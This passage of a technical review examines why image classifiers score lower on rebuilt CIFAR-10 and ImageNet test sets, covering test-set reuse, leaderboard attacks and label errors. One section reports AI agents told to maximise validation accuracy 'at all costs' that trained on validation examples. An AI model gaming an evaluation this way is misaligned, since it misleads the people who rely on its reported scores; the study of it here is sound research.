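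Anzaku and colleagues also propose a stricter metric, on which the gap is only 0 to 6 points. For an image with k valid labels, they compare the model's top k guesses with those labels. They then average the results within each group of images that have the same number of labels and weight the groups equally, so the 161 old images with five labels count as much as the 39,394 with one. This metric is too different from top-1 accuracy to show how much of the original drop came from multi-label images, though it may be a sensible way to test whether models can recognise several objects. Anzaku and colleagues attribute the drop largely to single-label scoring, but they find that some difference remains after they account for the number of labels.

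Wrong labels may also contribute. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 66 classifiers all got the same 726 of the 10,000 new images wrong (7.3%), and 1,892 of the 50,000 old ones (3.8%). According to human relabelling, 67% of these new images and 61% of these old ones have a wrong label. Mislabelled images that every classifier got wrong would then make up about 4.8% of the new test set and 2.3% of the old, which could account for roughly 2.5 points of the drop. The higher share in the new set is surprising, given that Recht and colleagues checked every new image by hand, and the estimate again compares two different relabelling projects.

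These contributions should not be added to the 8 points from the matching bias. Workers were presumably less likely to tick mislabelled or cluttered pictures, so the explanations overlap.

### Whether people find the new images harder

The original team does not seem to have published a direct reply to Engstrom and colleagues. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which three members of the original team co-wrote, comes closest. It argues that an ideal classifier should score about the same on old and new images because people had thoroughly reviewed such test sets for correct labels. It also argues that people do score about the same on both.

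The evidence for this comes from Shankar and colleagues, whose five labellers were all co-authors. They practised on old images only and wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart. They then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in shuffled order, and could consult 100 training pictures of each class. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting an answer as right if it matches any correct label for the image. The right-hand columns cover only the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which leaves out the dog breeds and other animals that people find hardest.

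| | Old images | New images | Old, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

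No person's overall score changed by more than 1 point. FixRes, a model trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored about the same as Person D on the old images but lost 5.9 points on the new ones, while Person D lost 0.9. This suggests that people's scores did not hold steady just because they had less room to fall.

The experiment has some weaknesses. With only 1,000 images per set, a drop in human accuracy of a point or two could go undetected. Persons A, B and C had reviewed labels for the same images before, though they took a six-month break, and D and E, who had not, did just as well. Anzaku and colleagues point out that it is unclear which version of ImageNet-V2 the new images came from, so the models' drop is hard to compare with the 11.7 points. The models all date from 2020 or earlier.

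The five labellers were almost as accurate on the new images as on the old, although the workers in Engstrom and colleagues' fresh vote selected the new images less often. Those workers were skimming grids of 48 pictures for pay, whereas the labellers had trained for the task and could take as long as they liked. Even the labellers may have found the new images slightly harder, since the median labelling time was a minute or less for 756 of the old images but only 714 of the new. Most likely, the matching bias let in somewhat less clear pictures, which lowered the models' accuracy by several points but barely affected that of careful people.

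### CIFAR-10

The same correction is impossible for CIFAR-10 because nobody voted on the images, so there are no selection frequencies to remeasure. The causes that Recht and colleagues could test, such as near-duplicates and poorly tuned settings, explain about 1 point of a typical 8-point drop. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), which introduced a method for adapting models to new test images, says that researchers "cannot even identify the distribution shifts" in CIFAR-10.1.

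A second rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2, also draws on Tiny Images but had different annotators. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) attributes the shift in both sets to changes in how people filtered the images. This explanation is plausible because the source was the same, but it doesn't identify what changed in the filtering. *Deephys* (2023) describes a tool for comparing what individual units in a network respond to. The units responded to nearly the same things in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, although accuracy was 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2, which the paper calls "very hard to explain". The misclassified images seemed to include more mislabelled and difficult ones, but this impression comes from examples rather than a count.

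A bias like the one in ImageNet may also have affected the new CIFAR-10 test set. The students who labeled the original dataset in 2009 had already gone through the pictures under each search term, so the remaining pictures included those they had rejected. Some new images may therefore have failed the students' check but passed the later one. Recht and colleagues knew that the remaining pictures might be harder to classify, and kept the new test set small partly for that reason. "Alley cat" was the only search term for which they had to examine every remaining picture. It is unknown how much the earlier rejections affected accuracy.

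The human evidence is also much weaker for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet. The nine students did no worse on the new images, but they saw only about the hardest 5% of each test set. With so few images, each student's score has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points. A model that scores 85% must also make about two thirds of its errors on images the students never saw. CIFAR-10H, a dataset Guo uses, already has about 50 human labels for every image in the old test set, so for a better test, researchers would only need to collect the same for the 2,000 new images.

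## How much does reusing a test set inflate scores?

The rebuilt test sets could not show how much adaptive overfitting there is on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because the new images also introduced a distribution shift. The steep slope on CIFAR-10 suggests only that a large effect is unlikely. Other researchers have studied test-set reuse without any shift, either mathematically or by splitting one collection of examples at random and reusing only one part. They found that an attacker can inflate a score by ten points or more using only earlier scores. Ordinary development has usually inflated scores by less than a point, and by much less on CIFAR-10.

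### An attack that needs only the scores

Imagine a contest with 10,000 test images, each with a hidden yes-or-no label. Contestants submit lists of answers and learn what percentage they got right. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack in which the contestant never looks at the images. A slightly stronger version goes like this:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers and note the scores.
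2. Take every list that scored below 50% and flip all its answers, so that it now scores above 50%.
3. For each image, give the answer that most of the lists give.

A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. After the flipping, every list is above 50%, by 0.4 points on average. Each of the 1,000 votes on an image is therefore right with probability 0.504. The number of right votes averages 504 with a standard deviation of about 15.8, and the majority is right if the number exceeds 500. The chance of this is about

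Φ(4 / 15.8) ≈ 0.60

So the final list scores about 60% on the test, although the contestant has learned nothing about images and would get 50% on new ones. Blum and Hardt's original version discards the lists that score below 50% instead of flipping them, which leaves about 500 votes and gives a score of about 57%. They prove that the inflation grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test images. The attack still works if the organiser rounds scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is one percentage point here.

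Submitting the best of the 1,000 random lists would gain much less than the majority vote. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best list would score about 51.6%. The majority vote does better because it combines small chance gains from all the lists.

Researchers mostly use the test set to pick the highest-scoring models. Wilson and colleagues estimated 46,000 ImageNet training runs. If every run produced a model with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the luckiest model would score about 0.75 percentage points too high on the 50,000 validation images. With ten times as many runs, the inflation would be about 0.84 points. It could be much larger only if later models accumulated the chance gains of earlier ones. This may happen to some extent, since researchers build on whatever scored well, but they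 have no reason to do it as efficiently as the attack.

### How many test images are enough?

If researchers choose all k models before seeing any scores, a test set can handle a very large k. A standard bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that no model's score is off by more than

√( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n )

For a test set of 10,000 images, the error is 2.3 points with a thousand models and 3.0 points with a million. To keep the error fixed, the number of images needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models.

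The bound fails when people choose models in response to earlier scores, as in the attack. How many images they then need depends on what the organiser reports:

| What the organiser reports | Test images needed grow with | Increase if submissions go from 1,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score of every submission | k | 100 times |
| A score for every submission, protected as well as possible | √k | 10 times |
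| Only scores that clearly beat the record | log k | 1.7 times |

The middle row gives the general worst case, in which the organiser may, for instance, add carefully chosen noise to the scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, report that the test set size needed to answer k queries accurately grows as √k when each query can depend on earlier answers. Equivalently, *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) states that, under standard assumptions, no computationally efficient method can keep its answers valid for more than about n² such queries on a test set of n examples.

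The last row is Blum and Hardt's proposal, the Ladder. The organiser compares each new submission with the best score so far. If the submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the previous best score. A random list that scores 50.3% is then useless to an attacker unless it beats the best score by that margin.

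The proof works by counting the possible histories of the record. With a margin of 1 point, the record can rise at most about 100 times, no matter how many submissions there are. Contestants learn only when it rose and to what value, so far fewer histories are possible than if they saw every score. Each history leads a given contestant to one particular sequence of models, and the bound for models chosen in advance can be applied to all of these sequences at once. Blum and Hardt conclude that the error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n.

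This guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 images, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows an error of about 16 points even with the best margin, which is more than the attack achieves against exact scores. The Ladder did much better in simulation. Blum and Hardt ran a version of the attack on 4,000 labels, using a Ladder that sets its own margin at about one standard error of the difference between two models' scores. Its error stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of k random lists, while scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest, and the Ladder ranked them almost exactly as the ordinary leaderboard had.

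A contestant with many accounts can weaken the Ladder, because it keeps a separate record of the best score for each account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record per place on the leaderboard instead of one per contestant, which avoids the problem.

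Nobody runs a Ladder for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and anyone can compute exact scores on them. But Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may behave as if there were one. Someone who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best uses the test set in much the same way. This plausibly describes how a field reacts to published results. It fits tuning less well, because a researcher may look at dozens of scores and act on small differences.

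### What happened in Kaggle contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest but learn their private scores, which decide the winner, only at the end. Because both parts come from the same source, adaptive overfitting should make public scores systematically higher than private ones.

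In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the busiest of which had 35,247 submissions. Heavy overfitting would have made public scores keep rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 contests, the two scores rose together and stayed close to equal. The organisers of the other contest confirmed that its public and private test data were not a proper random split.

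In most contests, the average public score across all submissions was within 2 points of the average private score, and it was below the private score about as often as above it. Five contests had larger gaps. One was the contest with the faulty split, and another had test data from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples.

Overfitting should be worst among the best submissions, since their creators probably used the public scores the most. Roelofs and colleagues therefore looked at the top 10% of submissions in the four busiest contests. In two contests, public and private scores still agreed closely. Public scores were about a point higher than private scores in the third and about a point lower in the fourth.

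A stricter check did find traces of overfitting. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often a purely random split would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially in the top 10%, and least common in each team's first submission, as one would expect from adaptive overfitting. However, the calculation treats submissions as independent, although many probably came from the same standard software. In contests with hundreds of thousands of test examples, it also flags gaps too small to matter.

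The team suggests 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, which both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet meet. Still, the Kaggle results may understate overfitting on academic benchmarks. Contestants have good reason to distrust small gains in their public scores because a hidden score decides the prize, a check that researchers publishing CIFAR-10 results don't face.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

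Some widely used ImageNet code selects models on the same images it uses for the final score. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) note that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, checks accuracy on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version of the model with the highest accuracy. They deliberately tuned models on test sets to measure how this affects scores.

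Researchers pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew new training, validation and test sets for each run, with about 11,040 images in each of the last two. In each run, they trained a network 30 times with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed. They then picked the version with the best validation accuracy and the version with the best test accuracy. The difference between the two versions' test accuracies is the inflation from tuning on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight networks and repeated the experiment on four other datasets, training 36,000 models in total.

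The table gives the range over the eight models for each dataset, in percentage points. MNIST-1D is a small artificial dataset based on handwritten digits, and the last three are language tasks.

| Dataset | Test examples | Average inflation | Run-to-run standard deviation | Runs with no inflation | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 48% | None |
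| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41% | None |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 20% | Two neighbours swapped |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 13% | Two neighbours swapped |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 26% | None |

The inflation on CIFAR-10 is tiny, well below what luck alone could produce. A network with 94% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.23 points on 11,040 images, so the luckiest of 30 equally good networks with independent errors would score about 0.46 points too high. The actual inflation is lower partly because the networks were not equally good. In almost half the runs, the same network scored highest on both the validation and the test images, so tuning on the test set gained nothing in those runs.

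Fregonara and colleagues also scored the selected CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set. The test-tuned versions averaged 86.12% and the validation-tuned versions 86.16%, so there was no sign that the extra accuracy carried over to new images.

They stress that the inflation is smaller than the variation between runs, and argue that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they say so. That comparison slightly understates the problem. Averaging over ten runs would cut a standard deviation of 0.25 points to a standard error of about 0.08, but it would not reduce the inflation, because tuning on the test set never lowers the score. The rankings also held up because the team tuned every model in the same way. If researchers tune a new method on the test images and compare it with a baseline that was not tuned on them, the new method gets an advantage of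 0.1 or 0.2 points, about as much as Cutout added to a Shake-Shake network's score on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

The experiment covers only a mild form of reuse. Random search ignores earlier scores when it chooses the next settings, and 30 attempts are few compared with the number a whole field makes over the years. The team also didn't test ImageNet. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, 2024) studied Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. It found statistically significant adaptive overfitting to the validation data on 41 of 48 classification tasks. Adding a protective algorithm similar to the Ladder reduced the overfitting by 12%, but the selected models were on average 0.3% worse on unseen data. Automated tuning can therefore overfit a reused set, and Schröder warns that this matters most where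 data is scarce.

### Why ordinary reuse does so little damage

Several groups have tried to explain why reusing a test set inflates scores less than it could in the worst case. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) review these explanations and test one of them in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

Mania and colleagues (2019) argue that picking the model with the best test score inflates that score little because models make similar errors. If two models were right and wrong on exactly the same images, neither could outscore the other by chance. If 1,000 models with a true accuracy of 95% were scored on 10,000 images and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.7 points above the group's average. If each pair of models differed in correctness on only 1% of the images, the gap would be about 0.2 points.

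The 66 ImageNet classifiers in Guo's study shared far more errors than independent models would. Many of these shared errors come from wrong labels, which limit the role of luck just as much as hard images do. Similarity is therefore a convincing explanation for why reusing a test set inflates scores so little in ordinary development. It doesn't protect against an attacker, whose random lists disagree with one another on half the images.

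Feldman and colleagues (2019) argue that reusing a test set inflates scores less when there are more classes. Random guesses on a 1,000-class problem are right 0.1% of the time, and their accuracy on 50,000 images has a standard deviation of only 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for a two-class problem. Each score therefore reveals much less about the labels. Someone deliberately overfitting to the test set could get around this by starting with a decent classifier and choosing at random between its two most likely classes for each image, which makes the problem nearly a two-class one.

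The evidence that having many classes reduces overfitting in practice is weak, and CIFAR-10 has only ten anyway. Schröder looked for the effect and found no less overfitting on tasks with more classes. Fregonara and colleagues saw more inflation on their two-class language tasks than on CIFAR-10, but the language tasks also had much smaller test sets, which could explain the difference.

### Recipes that fit in a few words

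The third explanation is that successful models are easy to describe. Arora and Zhang (2021) propose estimating overfitting from the length of the message needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. Short messages can specify only a limited number of models, so the bound for models chosen in advance can cover all of them. If thirty yes-or-no choices are enough to specify how to train a model, there are about a billion possible recipes. With 95% probability, every resulting model's score on 10,000 test images is within 3.5 points of its true accuracy, however many experiments someone ran to find the best one.

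Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with AI agents, each an instance of the language model Claude Opus. An "explorer" agent repeatedly changed its training code and received each new model's score on a validation set, but could not see the validation examples. Whenever it reached a new best score, another agent summarised its approach in 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A fresh agent then received only this summary and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model. The team used eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For these two, they split the standard evaluation images in half, using one half for validation and the other for a final check.

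The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on the held-out half, even after up to several hundred attempts. With 32-token messages, the fresh agents matched the explorer at 38 of 41 points in its search, and the three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The messages carried useful information, since without them the fresh agents did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt.

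In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, much as in the Ladder but without any score. It did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. The team limited it to 50 attempts and seven improvements, which allows about 14 million possible sequences of answers by the last improvement, few enough to give useful guarantees. On CIFAR-10, the final model scored about 94% on 5,000 validation images, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 points below that score to 2 points above. Across the five classification datasets, the actual gap between validation and held-out accuracy was at most 1.9 points.

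To see what happens when agents do overfit, the team told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples. For several tasks, the team also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points in these searches, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents with 128-token messages failed to reproduce the explorer's result in every one of those 38 cases, but in only 6 of the other 64.

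These runs test cheating more than tuning. The agents often trained on the validation examples, and the resulting gaps were far larger than the 0.1 or 0.2 points that Fregonara and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The method also counted a fresh agent as matching the explorer if it came within 5% of the explorer's score. For a model with 94% accuracy, that is almost 5 points, so the method could not detect the small inflation that would matter when comparing leading models.

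Applying the result to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet raises a further problem. A message such as "use this optimiser with that network" can be short because the agent receiving it already has information about which recipes work, and this may come from papers by researchers who chose the recipes using these same test images. Arora and Zhang's imaginary expert lacks such knowledge. Comparing the two halves of the evaluation set would not reveal the problem, because past researchers used both halves and any inherited inflation would raise both scores. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have absorbed information about the validation sets during training, and recommend repeating the experiment on newer data. For now, their results are good evidence that a single search need not overfit, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of reuse on these two datasets.

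### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder works because few submissions set a new record. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a leaderboard judges models on several criteria and users can choose how to weight them. Suppose three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks. The first is best for a user who cares only about the first task, the second for a user who weights both equally, and the third for a user who cares only about the second task. Each sets a record for some user, so the organiser has to release information about all three.

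With a fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows only with log k. But it rises exponentially with the number of criteria, and once that number reaches some multiple of log k, the required size is √k, as if the organiser reported on every submission. When k is a million, log k is only about 14, though the proof does not establish how large the multiple is. The result also depends heavily on how users weight the criteria. If they only ever compare models on one criterion at a time, the number of criteria has to be about as large as k before the required size reaches √k.

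Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four collections of language model tests. They created thousands of random rules for choosing which of two existing models should answer each question. They then combined the rules that did well into a final system by majority vote, as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one version, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a system's results on every task unless an earlier system was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. A "false winner" is a final system that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The score gaps are 90th percentiles over 250 trials, in percentage points.

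| Benchmark | Score gap, overall records only | Score gap, results by task | False winners, overall records only | False winners, results by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

By itself, reporting only records still produced many false winners on three of the four benchmarks. The attacker could exploit records that were only slightly better than the last. When Allouah and Duchi required records to improve by more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell from 56% to 8% with overall records and from 93% to 67% with results by task.

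Top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet is a single criterion, so the finding does not undermine the reassuring results for image classifiers. It is more relevant to papers that judge a method by accuracy, robustness and several other measures at once, where many variants can each be best on some measure. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their attack used 2,048 random systems on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Measuring the effect in practice would require tracing which comparisons developers act on and checking whether the gains persist on fresh data.

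## How common are wrong labels and duplicate images?

Many of the errors that ImageNet models share are actually errors in the labels. According to the most thorough relabelling so far, about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 the figure is below 1%, but about 3% of the test images have a near-copy in the training set or elsewhere in the test set. Correcting these faults changes some scores by five or six points and others hardly at all. It reorders a few models with similar scores, but the best models still rank highest.

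### Two early relabellings of ImageNet

ImageNet's original workers judged one class name at a time, so someone asked about "passenger car" might accept a school bus without knowing that "school bus" is also a class. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) therefore asked people to judge several class names side by side.

Nobody can weigh up 1,000 class names, so the team used image classifiers to shortlist them for each image. From 19 models, they chose six whose suggestions covered 97% of the labels that five computer-vision experts had given to 256 images. They always added the original label to the shortlist. If all the models agreed with that label, the team kept it without asking anyone, as they did for about half of the 50,000 images. For the rest, five people marked each suggested class as present, absent or uncertain. The team combined their answers with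 a statistical method that estimates how reliable each person is. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote because non-experts struggle to identify species. The resulting set, known as ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and leaves 3,163 images without any.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model to find suspicious labels and asked people to check only those. Their method, confident learning, first computes the model's average confidence in each class over the images with that label. If an image labelled "tick" gets a higher "scorpion" score than the average image labelled "scorpion", the method counts it as a possible scorpion mislabelled as a tick. It uses these counts to estimate the total number of wrong labels, then flags that many images,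 starting with those where another class's score exceeds the given label's score by the most.

The method flagged 5,440 ImageNet images. Five workers looked at each, and for 2,916 of them (5.8% of the validation set), fewer than three workers chose the original label as the single right answer. Experts then examined 1,000 unflagged images and found problems with the labels of 16%, so Northcutt and colleagues estimate that the true error rate is closer to 20%.

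That figure is too high if an error means a label that matches nothing in the picture. In 9.1% of the unflagged images, the experts saw both the official class and another class. Not counting these as errors, 6.9% of the unflagged images have a wrong label, which is about 6% of the whole validation set. The flagged images add 3.4%, or 4.6% if we include those on which the workers reached no majority, which brings the total to 10% or 11%.

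### ReImageNet

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, which relabels all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They trained seven annotators and sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related ones, so that nobody had to remember the whole list. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied its pictures, looked up the concepts and wrote a definition of each class that fitted the pictures. These definitions often differed from the official ones. The "tiger cat" pictures include striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The class "ear, spike" officially means an ear of grain, but most of its pictures show corn.

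The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. Software suggested some boxes and listed 20 likely classes with example pictures. At first the team tried to label every visible object, but some were only a few dozen pixels across, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. They then limited the labels to objects that stand out on first viewing. To check consistency, they gave several annotators the same images without telling them. Some corrections required research. A reverse image search traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, so the snake was a sidewinder, which looks almost identical.

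The counts of images show where the headline figures come from:

| ImageNet classes in the picture | Official label valid | Official label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | – | 1,886 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 images, or 12.1%. A third of all images (33.3%) show several classes, and 3.8% show none.

These labels are not final either. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier trial on 625 classes, in which annotators rechecked images where the language model GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels. They adopted or added the model's answer in about half of these cases. Volkov and colleagues have therefore begun a second pass using suggestions from such models, and expect only small changes. They acknowledge that the suggestions may sway the annotators,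 who are not wildlife experts.

### Why the estimates differ

Published error rates for ImageNet range from the contest organisers' 0.3% (5 in 1,500 images) to Northcutt and colleagues' 20%. The rates differ partly because the studies count different things as errors, as the recalculation above shows, and partly because people checked different images. ReaL's raters never saw the half of the images on which the models agreed with the official label, so each of those images has one label however many objects it shows. That is largely why only 14.9% of images have several labels in ReaL, compared with 33.3% in ReImageNet. Among the images that ReaL's raters did see, the share is about 30%.

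Unclear classes cause disagreement even between careful teams. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), ecologists reviewed the 269 classes of wild animals and judged that 11.5% lack a clear definition and 11.9% overlap with another class. ReImageNet settles such cases with new definitions, which other teams may not share.

Guo compared the two full relabellings, ReImageNet and ReaL, on 48,912 images. The official label is wrong according to both on 3,008 images, according to only ReImageNet on 2,402, and according to only ReaL on 4,448. The relabellings agree on 86% of images, but they would agree on about 77% by chance if each marked the same number of labels wrong at random. The overall share of wrong labels, somewhere between a tenth and a sixth, is therefore much better established than whether any particular label is wrong.

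### What correction does to the scores

Under both relabellings, an answer is correct if it names any valid class in the image. Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models this way, leaving out the images with no valid class. The table gives their accuracy in percent. The last column covers the 2,763 images that show a single class but have the wrong official label.

| Model | Type | Official labels | New labels | Rank, old → new | Official label wrong |
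|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet-trained | 91.3 | 91.4 | 1 → 1 | 35.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet-trained | 89.8 | 90.5 | 2 → 2 | 36.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet-trained | 87.1 | 88.2 | 3 → 5 | 36.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image–text | 86.7 | 89.0 | 4 → 3 | 42.6 |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet-trained | 86.5 | 87.7 | 5 → 7 | 35.9 |
| SigLIP2 | Image–text | 85.8 | 88.4 | 6 → 4 | 43.0 |
| SigLIP | Image–text | 84.9 | 87.9 | 7 → 6 | 43.7 |
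| GPT-5.4 | Language | 72.5 | 77.6 | 8 → 8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | Language | 71.0 | 77.0 | 9 → 9 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 4 | Language | 69.5 | 74.9 | 10 → 10 | 45.9 |

The ImageNet-trained models learned the classes from ImageNet's labels. DINOv3 is an exception because it learned to represent images without labels, but in this test its answers came from the labels of the most similar ImageNet training images. Image–text models learn from captioned images and select the class name that best fits each picture. The language models described each image in free text, and software matched the description to the nearest class name.

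Relabelling raised the language models' accuracy the most, by five to six points, but they also made the most errors to begin with. It removed 17% to 21% of the original errors for both the language models and the image–text models, but at most 9% for the ImageNet-trained models and almost none for EVA-02. So the new labels help models that did not learn from ImageNet's old ones, whatever their starting accuracy.

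The top two and bottom three models kept their ranks, while the five in between, which are within 1.3 points of one another on the new labels, all changed places. Kisel and colleagues found the same pattern among 13 models on their 625 classes, where only the models ranked third to seventh changed places. Gains in that study reached 10.8 points, but they include up to 4.3 points from images with no valid class, for which any answer was accepted. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 77.6% on the new labels with free descriptions and 82.4% when given the full list of classes, so the matching step can noticeably affect a language model's score.

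The ranking of older models hardly changes under ReaL. Of the 30 models that Beyer and colleagues rescored, only two pairs of neighbours swap places. But recent progress looks smaller under ReaL. Each extra point of accuracy on the official labels went with 0.86 points on ReaL in the weaker half of the models, and 0.51 in the stronger half. Models near the ceiling have less room to improve, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, the best single model in the study, errors fell by 47% on the official labels and by 38% on ReaL.

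### Why old and new scores cannot be compared

Suppose a picture shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and its official label is "monitor". A model that names one of the three at random is right a third of the time on the official label and every time on the ReaL labels, which accept all three. ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on the official labels and 82.9% on ReaL, so the 82.9% does not show that it is better than another model with a published 80% on the official labels.

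Scores from different relabellings also can't be compared with each other. EVA-02 gets 90.7% to 90.8% on the official labels of three overlapping sets of validation images. On the same sets, it gets 96.3% with Shankar and colleagues' corrected labels, 91.4% with ReaL's and 84.7% with those of a third relabelling, ImageNetMultiLabel. To compare models fairly, researchers have to score them on the same images and labels. They can also use ReImageNet's boxes to test models on crops that contain one labelled object, so that each image again has a single correct answer.

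Multi-label scoring, which can accept more than one answer per image, still marks some correct answers wrong. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a multi-label version of ImageNet, where the best model scored about 97%. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were valid answers, and another 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

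### Why do models agree with wrong labels?

A model cannot predict random labeling mistakes, so if it often reproduces wrong labels, those mistakes must follow a pattern it has learned. Northcutt and colleagues tested for this on 1,428 ImageNet images for which workers had agreed on a different label from the official one. NASNet-Large, the best of their 34 models on the official labels, gave the wrong official label on 19.6% of these images and the corrected label on 66.3%. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, gave the wrong label on 6.5% and the corrected one on 82.4%. When the models were ranked by the corrected labels on these images, NASNet-Large fell from first place to 29th and ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

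They suggest that large models fit the systematic mistakes in the training labels more closely. Alternatively, years of tuning on the validation set may have favoured models that reproduce its mistakes, which would be a kind of adaptive overfitting. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The reversal in the ranking is also less reliable than it appears. On the corrected labels, a ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library came second, while one from another library, Keras, came 28th. The top twelve models all came from PyTorch, so model size cannot be the only factor. The choice of images may also have affected the ranking, because a ResNet-50 flagged them and proposed the new labels, which favours models that make similar predictions. On the full validation set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.

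ReImageNet offers better evidence because its annotators did not limit themselves to images that one model had flagged. On single-class images with a wrong official label, ImageNet-trained models name the right class 36% to 37% of the time and language models 46%. On single-class images with a correct official label, ImageNet-trained models do so 94% to 97% of the time and language models 77% to 81%. This suggests that models trained on ImageNet learn some of its labelling errors. However, the annotators saw suggestions from an image–text model, which may have biased the new labels in favour of models of that type.

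Models also learn which of several valid classes is likely to be the official label. More than three quarters of "desktop computer" pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that picking a valid label at random would match the official one on 30% of these pictures. The Noisy Student model matched it on 71%. This ability raises a model's ImageNet accuracy, but it is mostly an ability to guess the search query that someone used to find the picture.

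### Wrong labels and duplicates in CIFAR-10

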